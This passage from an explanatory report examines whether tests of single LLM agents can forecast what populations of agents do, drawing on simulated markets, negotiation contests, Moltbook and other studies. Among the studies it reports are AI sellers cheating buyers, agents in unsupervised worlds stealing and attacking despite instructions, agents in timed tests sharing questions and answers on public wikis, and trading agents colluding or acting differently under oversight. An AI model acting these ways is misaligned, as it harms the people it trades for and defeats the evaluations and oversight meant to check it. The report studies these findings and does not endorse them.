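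Requiring sellers to charge for the treatment they actually gave helped people but made the agents' market worse, so a regulator who relied on the human experiment would have got the direction of the effect wrong. People went from realising 13% of the possible gains from trade to 34%, while agents with no stated goal went from 47% to 9%. (The starting figures are not comparable, because human sellers also received 1.6 when they had no customers.) Under the rule, the agent sellers' average price fell to 2.70, but they still undertreated every buyer with a big problem. The agent buyers mostly looked at whether prices were low. In theory, they should work out from a seller's two prices which treatment is more profitable, and avoid sellers who gain by cheating.

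### A town where the money stopped at the firm

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 LLM agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food at 762 businesses, and those that owned businesses could set prices and pay wages. The program recorded every transfer of money. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

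The main comparison was between runs with one tourist arriving every two hours and runs with six arriving every hour, with eight or nine runs of each. Having twelve times as many tourists raised business revenue by a factor of 4.62. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. But total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that chance could easily produce, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of menu prices in either case.

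If a tester had told one owner that its restaurant was overflowing and asked what to charge, the agent might well have raised its prices. No one asked agents this in the town, and they used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 uses of all tools. A test that asks for a price measures what the agent would choose, but not how often it would think to change its price unprompted.

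The result is weaker evidence of how LLM agents run businesses in general. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were partly sticky by design, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the outcome. A town where nobody could change prices would have produced nearly the same price data. A limit on simultaneous conversations also made over 94% of invitations to talk fail, so workers had little chance to compare wages.

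In a separate experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees. Thirteen days later, they still had 97% of the money. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though studies usually measure their spending over months.

The conclusions also depended on how long the simulation ran. After two weeks, the correlation between agents' initial and final wealth ranks was 0.96, which suggests that rich agents stay rich. It was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26. The 12-week figure comes from only four runs and the 26-week figure from one, but all four 12-week runs had lower correlations than any of the two-week runs.

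### Strategies written once and played by hundreds

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models describe strategies in words and then turn them into computer code, which can respond to other players without querying the model again. They collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, half from prompts asking for selfish behaviour and half from prompts asking for concern for the group. Groups of 4 to 256 then played 20-round social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do.

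In the public goods game, each player has one unit of money and either keeps it or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all n players, so each receives 2c/n if c players contribute. Players who kept their unit still have it. Everyone ends up with 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 2/n of its own unit, which is 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

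In another game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half of its members contribute. In the last one, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, that regrows unless they take too much.

For each mixture of selfish and group-minded strategies, Willis and colleagues drew 200 random groups. Results from small groups sometimes failed to predict results in large ones. Groups of four using Gemini's strategies managed the shared resource well whatever the mixture, but groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was group-minded.

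The researchers also simulated 512 users who could see how well others' assistants were doing and tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful ones. The table gives averages over 100 runs, taken after the mix of models and attitudes had settled.

| Game | Share of possible welfare, groups of 4 | Share of possible welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
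|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of this collapse comes from the games rather than the models. In the public goods game, a player who contributes loses 0.50 in a group of four but 0.97 in a group of 64, so anyone who copies high earners has more reason to turn selfish in the larger group. A forecaster could have predicted the direction of the change from the payoffs alone. The simulation also estimates the size of the change and shows which models' strategies hold up longest as selfish users become more common.

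The method is also a compromise between testing one agent and simulating many. Developers can read a strategy before releasing it and play it against thousands of others with very little computation. But a model that chose each move as it played might depart from the strategy it wrote. These players also could not communicate or recognise one another. Real assistants may be able to do both, which could make cooperation easier.

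### Do pairs predict a market?

Negotiation usually involves two parties, so researchers can test many pairs of agents. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated a sale with every other agent, as well as two deals with several issues, such as rent and length of lease, where trading concessions can benefit both sides. The competition produced about 120,000 negotiations.

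The researchers had another model score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and concern for the other side, and for dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and in negotiations over several issues they earned more on average. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more, so warmth helped mainly by making failed negotiations less common.

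Whether these results would hold in a market depends first on who else is in it. If A_ij is what an agent with prompt i earns on average against one with prompt j, and x_j is the share of agents with prompt j, then prompt i earns Σ_j x_j A_ij on average. Suppose that agents are either warm or tough, and that a deal creates a gain of $100:

- a tough and a warm agent agree 90% of the time, and the tough one gets $60;
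- two warm agents agree 95% of the time and split the gain equally;
- two tough agents agree 40% of the time and also split it equally.

When 90% of agents are warm, a tough agent earns an average of $50.60 per negotiation and a warm one earns $46.35. When half are warm, the tough agent earns $37.00 and the warm one $41.75. Warm agents earn more than tough ones whenever fewer than about 71% of agents are warm. So a prompt that wins a tournament may do badly once many people copy it, though a forecaster can work this out from the results for pairs of agents.

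That calculation fails if agents can look for another partner after a failed negotiation, which the competition did not allow. Suppose agents in the half-warm market can try up to three partners and stop after their first deal. The tough agent's average earnings rise from $37.00 to about $54.50, because most of its failed negotiations now only delay a deal. The warm agent's rise only from $41.75 to about $45.10, so toughness becomes the better choice even though the agents and the pairs are the same. To predict a market from results on pairs, a forecaster therefore has to know what happens after a failed negotiation and test whether agents bargain differently when they know other partners are available.

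### Agents that bargained for real people

In Anthropic's trial *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then bargained in an online marketplace without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

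Three more markets ran in parallel with the same people and items, but participants did not exchange the goods. In two of the four markets, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

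A seller gains $2.68 from switching to Opus, but loses most of it if the buyer switches too. If everyone upgraded, prices would rise by about 23 cents on average, based on these estimates. A better negotiator benefits largely at the other side's expense, so testing one agent against a fixed opponent is a poor way to forecast what happens as the better model spreads.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice that their agents were doing worse. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. If users cannot tell their agents are doing badly, forecasters should not assume they will quickly switch to better ones.

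Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices those sellers had requested. A trial of 69 people could miss a moderate effect, so this is only weak evidence that instructions do not matter. The MIT competition, with far more negotiations, found clear differences between prompts on the same model. However, *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's larger follow-up, again found that the choice of model made more difference than the instructions. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with other models and instructions.

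The follow-up also measured how well the agents knew what their owners wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The markets fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents didn't know their owners' preferences well enough, and less because of how they traded.

### Agents left alone for two weeks

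*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, reported by news outlets in November 2026, that left AI agents unsupervised in five simulated worlds. Each world had ten agents, which had to keep up their energy to survive and could vote on new rules. All the agents had instructions not to steal, attack others or set fires, but the program did not stop them from doing so. Four worlds each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

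After 15 days, all the agents in the simulated worlds running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were alive, and all the agents in the worlds running on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini were dead. Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, reports 683 crimes in the Gemini world, 183 in the Grok world, two in the GPT world and none in the Claude world.

Only three of the ten agents in the mixed world survived, and Yetman reports that Claude agents committed crimes there. If each model had behaved as it did among copies of itself, every Claude and Gemini agent would have survived, and no Claude agent would have committed a crime. Models in the pricing and asset-market experiments also behaved differently when mixed with other models.

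The evidence is thin, however. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same general pattern, but they published figures for only one run of each, so it is unclear how much the number of survivors varies by chance. The results are a good reason to test mixed populations, but they are too limited to reliably predict what any particular mixture will do.

### When a simulation is worth its cost

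The 100-agent town used 21.5 billion tokens (the word pieces a language model processes), or about 520,000 per simulated hour. Showing that a rare disaster has a probability below 0.1% would take 3,000 runs. At two simulated weeks per run, they would use about 500 billion tokens in total. Calculating the outcome is better than simulating it when the forecaster can list the situations an agent will face and measure its response to each, as with agents that follow a majority.

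Simulation is worth running when the forecaster cannot make that list. Few people would have thought to measure how often a restaurant owner considers changing a price, or whether an assistant waits for a second offer. A few live runs can reveal which decisions matter. The forecaster can then test those decisions in single agents and use surrogates for the thousands of runs needed to estimate a probability.

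The number of runs needed to compare two versions of a market depends on how much the outcome varies between runs. If its standard deviation is s, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the 5% significance level takes about 16s²/d² runs of each version. For example, if a store's daily refund claims have a standard deviation of 500, testing whether a new policy changes them by 250 takes about 64 runs with each policy.

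Matching the runs can reduce this number. Regmi and colleagues reused the same random seeds, which fix a simulation's chance events, across different versions of the town. If matched runs have a correlation of 0.8, the store needs only about 13 pairs. The benefit is smaller when most of the variation comes from the language model's randomness, because reusing the seeds may not reproduce the model's outputs.

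Even a few matched pairs of runs can be enough to detect an effect if it is consistent. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in nine pairs, each main outcome moved in the same direction in all nine. Median wealth, for example, fell by 23% on average. If the model made no difference, the chance of such agreement on any one outcome would be 2/2⁹, or 0.4%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but memory may still matter, because that test had only six pairs and a single pair moving the other way is enough to make such a small test inconclusive.

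Another way to choose the number of runs is to resample a pilot. Vaccaro and colleagues took 200 practice negotiations per agent, drew random samples of different sizes from them, and checked how often the same agent won. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same agent usually won at least 95% of the time. This shows that the ranking is stable for those agents in that scenario, but another scenario could have a different winner.

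More runs of one design cannot correct for a choice that all of them share, such as the wording of the prompt. Suppose the average number of refund claims has a standard deviation of 300 across reasonable wordings, and the number in each run has a standard deviation of 500 across runs of the same wording. With 100 runs of one wording, the standard error is √(300² + 500²/100), or about 304. If the 100 runs are instead split evenly among ten wordings, it is √(300²/10 + 500²/100), or about 107. The store should therefore try different prompts, models and market rules before adding more runs of any one design.

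## Testing a forecast against agents in real use

A forecast that holds up across many prompts, models and market rules can still be wrong about the agents people use. Suppose the store forecasts 6,000 refund claims on its next sale day. It would learn something different from checking that forecast against another simulation, the claims that real assistants file, or what human customers did before they had assistants.

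| What the forecast has to match | What a match supports |
|---|---|
| A simulation in which a language model makes every decision | The calculation or surrogate is accurate for those agents, prompts and rules |
| Agents working for their owners in a real market | The forecast works in practice, under similar conditions |
| Records of human behaviour | LLM agents can stand in for people in that setting |

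Most of the successful forecasts of majority-following, information cascades and simulated crashes matched the results of other simulations. A forecast of agents' behavior can be right even if people behave differently. For example, the AI sellers in Erlei and Meub's simulated market cheated far more uniformly than people did, but someone forecasting the behavior of AI sellers needs the agents' figures.

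The best-known criticism of LLM simulations mainly concerns their use as substitutes for people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed this research in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* According to the summary of that review by Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, a number of studies ignored earlier work on simulation or did not properly show that their results were accurate enough for their purpose. Many relied on believability, asking human judges whether an agent's dialogue could have come from a person, but a simulated town can have believable conversations and still produce the wrong prices. Zhao and colleagues also found that papers often used evidence about individual agents to support claims about a whole population. A store would make the same mistake if it checked that one assistant writes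 sensible claims and concluded that its forecast of 6,000 was sound. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such audits before researchers use simulations as scientific evidence.

### What changes after the measurement

The model, prompt and memory behind a measured response function can all change. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update the models they host without notice, so a firm may not be running the model it tested. To detect a change, the forecaster has to measure the response probabilities again. A single different answer is not enough, because frontier models in one study that Ren and colleagues review repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. If an assistant filed a claim in 60% of 200 trials last month and in 45% of 200 trials today, the difference is about three standard errors,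 so the assistant has probably changed. With 200 trials each time, a change of less than ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

An assistant tested without web access may look up other customers' complaints in real use, and errors may enter its memory. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which false entries in a trading agent's memory persisted from one session to the next, so one error could affect many later decisions. The forecaster also rarely knows which models the customers' assistants run on or which assistants exchange information.

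Owners can also affect the number of claims. If 9,500 assistants propose a claim and their owners approve 70% of the proposals, the store receives 6,650 claims. Testing the assistant alone cannot measure this approval rate, which might jump after a news report about the refunds.

Finally, agents or their owners may react to the forecast itself. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, call this performative prediction and give the example of algorithms whose predictions of house prices influence those prices. Suppose 4,000 assistants will each file a claim regardless of the store's forecast, and one more will file for every two claims in the published forecast. If the store publishes a forecast of 4,000 claims, it will get 6,000. Only a forecast of 8,000, the solution of x = 4,000 + x/2, stays correct after publication.

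### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that behaviour measured under one policy may change under another, because people adapt. Suppose a government sees that unemployment has been lower in years of high inflation and raises inflation to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect prices to rise faster, they set wages and prices to match, and the old relationship may disappear.

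A language model that isn't retrained will respond to the same text with the same probabilities, whatever the store's policy is. The critique still applies if the forecaster has measured the response to only part of that text. For example, if customers have 14 days to make a single claim, an assistant that sees a $100 price cut on the first day might file at once with probability 0.30, because the price could fall further. If the store allows only one day, the same assistant might file at once with probability 0.90. A store that treated 0.30 as a fixed trait when it switched to the one-day limit would expect 3,000 first-day claims from 10,000 assistants and receive 9,000.

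The store can avoid this error by putting the new policy into the prompt and measuring again before adopting it. Governments cannot easily do this with workers and firms, so a fixed model is an advantage. But the second measurement also goes out of date if the assistants build up different memories under the new policy, owners rewrite their instructions, or the developer retrains the model. The critique applies fully to programs that keep learning, such as Q-learning sellers.

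Supervision can also change behaviour. Ren and colleagues report that, in an experiment, regulatory oversight reduced collusion among trading agents, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. Agents that know a regulator is testing them may therefore behave differently once the test ends.

A model that has predicted well in the past may not predict the effects of a new policy. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a barometer, whose reading helps predict the weather but does not cause it. A forecasting rule that has worked in ten ordinary sales may be good enough for an eleventh, but for a policy that no store has tried, the forecaster also needs evidence that the model represents how the assistants decide.

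### How to run the test

A sound test has five steps:

1. Record the forecast, the measure of success and the analysis before anyone knows the outcome. When Itkin did this for groups of arguing agents, an earlier contrast between two models disappeared.
2. Test on new situations, such as other products, larger populations and different networks, as well as on new runs of the old ones. Old data may also be in the model's training text. Ren and colleagues report that trading agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% when the test period came after the model's training cutoff.
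3. Score the probabilities, so that a forecast of 51% does not count the same as one of 99%.
4. Score the simple baselines on the same outcomes.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change.

For the third step, a common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

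Suppose the store wants to predict which of ten sale days will bring a wave of more than 5,000 claims. Waves came on 20% of past sale days, so the baseline forecast is 20% for each day. A population model instead gives 70% for three of the days and 5% for the other seven. Waves then come on two of the three 70% days and on no others.

| Days | Number | Squared error per day, baseline | Squared error per day, model |
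|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave 70%, wave came | 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Model gave 70%, no wave | 1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Model gave 5%, no wave | 7 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Average over all days | 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The model's score is clearly better than the baseline's, but ten days are too few to trust the result. If one of the two waves had come on a day with a 5% forecast, the model's score would have been 0.20, worse than the baseline's 0.16.

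### Moltbook and its human owners

The largest public record of agents in real use comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, as people do on Reddit. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed its first eight months, which included 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

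Some patterns were stable. In seven monthly samples, the rate at which a post gained comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age, much as on human social media. Posts with ten times as many comments had about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit they have about ten times as many. Other patterns changed after the launch, including the shape of the distribution of comments per post. The number of agents active each week fell by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000. Someone who had measured the stable patterns in spring could have predicted them for August. But De Marzo and colleagues measured these patterns in the whole population, so their results do not show that tests of single agents would have predicted them.

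It is also unclear how much of this was the agents' own behaviour. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, most of which never posted.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure the owners' influence from the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, so a person who prompts an agent between those times makes its posting irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Gaps of four hours each give 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that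 scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six themes that drew wide attention, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account.

These shares are rough guesses. Irregular posting can have other causes, and Li found no significant link between an account's timing and either the promotional content of its posts or the characteristics of its owner. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details. Li writes that human-influenced accounts came back first, but elsewhere attributes a rise in regular posting to autonomous agents resuming before the owners did. De Marzo and colleagues argue that people could not have directed each interaction because there was too much activity. Both views could be right if owners started many popular themes and agents wrote most of the replies.

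Owners may also have mattered over longer periods. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 agents and found that over several weeks each agent's output became less varied and slightly more like other agents' output. They also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners whose agents' output stayed varied tended to supply broader material and revise it when the agent became repetitive. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between owners may explain the link. Still, a forecaster who tested only the agents would have missed this possible reason why some stayed varied.

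Local conventions may be easier to find than global ones. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that agents responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of particular communities. An earlier study that Lai and colleagues cite found that the population as a whole did not settle on shared norms. Both findings can be true if each community has its own norms.

### Agents on a public wiki

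A smaller episode gives better evidence about agents without individual owners. In May and June 2026, agents taking timed tests on OpenAI's evaluation systems found they could edit a few small German wikis and used them to share questions and answers. No one had asked them to cooperate, and each agent lost its memory when its test ended. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies 1,201 accounts from this episode. The public record includes every edit and what each agent could have seen before making it.

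Agents joining an existing page chose among pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the recent edits they could see. If a page accounted for 20 of the last 100 edits, they chose it about a fifth of the time. The researchers turned this into a simple model in which an agent creates a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and joins the page where that edit was made.

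| Accounts that wrote on a page | Share of pages, model | Share of pages, actual |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

This is a close match for such a simple rule. However, De Marzo and colleagues built the model afterwards, and took the 0.26 and each account's number of edits from the same record. A similar model of how agents chose usernames, in which 7% of name parts are new and the rest are copies, is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the 7% partly to match the count of the most common part. Comparing the model's 477 uses of that part with the actual 432 is therefore not an independent test.

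The models describe how concentrated the agents' choices become, but not which choices become most common. "Watcher" was common in usernames on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June, apparently only because some agents had used them first. A forecaster could show a single agent a page and measure how often it copies each form, but nobody has yet used such measurements to forecast a new episode.

### Missing data on trading

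There is even less field evidence for markets. Ren and colleagues reported in a November 2026 survey that none of the studies they reviewed measured herding in live agent trading or recorded coordination across firms in a live market. A single firm's records cannot show whether its agents sell at the same time as other firms' agents. Simulations and laboratory tests have also produced conflicting results. Agents herded less than people in the Federal Reserve experiments, but in another study models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

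Some of the missing measurements are already possible. A standard economic measure of herding compares the share of traders buying an asset with the share expected if they had decided independently. Ren and colleagues suggest applying it to public competitions where agents trade cryptocurrency and anyone can check the trades on a blockchain. This would show whether the agents made similar trades, but not why. To separate copying from a shared response to news, a researcher would also need to know each agent's model version, what it had read, and whether its owner had intervened. The Bank of England is using simulations to study how agents might herd under stress, and testing the results will require the same field data.

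### Forecasting or preparing for surprises

Researchers disagree about how much effort forecasting deserves. Some think large populations of agents follow laws with a few parameters that a forecaster can fit. De Marzo and colleagues argue that the methods of complexity science can describe collective behaviour even when each agent remains a black box. The wiki model, Moltbook's stable patterns and the simulated groups whose fitted equations also held for new questions support this view. A law with few parameters is also easy to refit after a model update and easy to prove wrong.

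Kolt and colleagues assume the opposite, that neither engineers nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause. They recommend acting early on incomplete evidence and revising the rules as new information arrives. They argue mainly that in connected systems the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of precaution only adds up. If a fault in a trading tool affects ten firms today and the number doubles daily, it will affect 1,280 after a week. Waiting three more days for better evidence would raise that to 10,240, eight times as many.

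Market design could limit the damage from such surprises. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents trade in markets partly separated from the human economy, perhaps with their own currency, so that a crash among agents would not immediately spread. They acknowledge that a fully sealed market would be useless and that no single company or government controls the degree of separation. The proposal therefore needs cooperation that is hard to arrange before a crisis.

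The essay *models of society are built on models of agents* argues that aiming for prediction is a mistake, because an observer can learn the future of some systems only by running them. It concedes that an observer can sometimes put limits on what will happen, for example when a population has a maximum growth rate. Such a limit is itself a forecast, and it is often enough to design a safeguard. An exchange that knows the most its agents could sell in a minute can decide how much buying capacity to arrange in reserve without predicting when the next crash will happen.

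Designers also need forecasts to avoid choosing a harmful safeguard, such as the stop-loss orders that deepened crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulations. But a forecast based on earlier versions of the assistants can't rule out a surprise after a model update. Forecasts deserve more weight relative to reserves and limits when agents change slowly enough for the forecaster to measure and test them again.

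Even an imprecise probability can justify a precaution. Suppose that pausing refunds for a day costs the store $50,000 and would certainly prevent a wave costing $3 million. Pausing is worthwhile on average if the probability of a wave is above 50,000/3,000,000, or about 1.7%. If a forecaster can say only that the probability is between 5% and 30%, pausing is still worthwhile, because the whole range is above 1.7%. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, the store can't tell from the forecast whether pausing is worthwhile on average, and it has to consider whether it could survive a $3 million loss.
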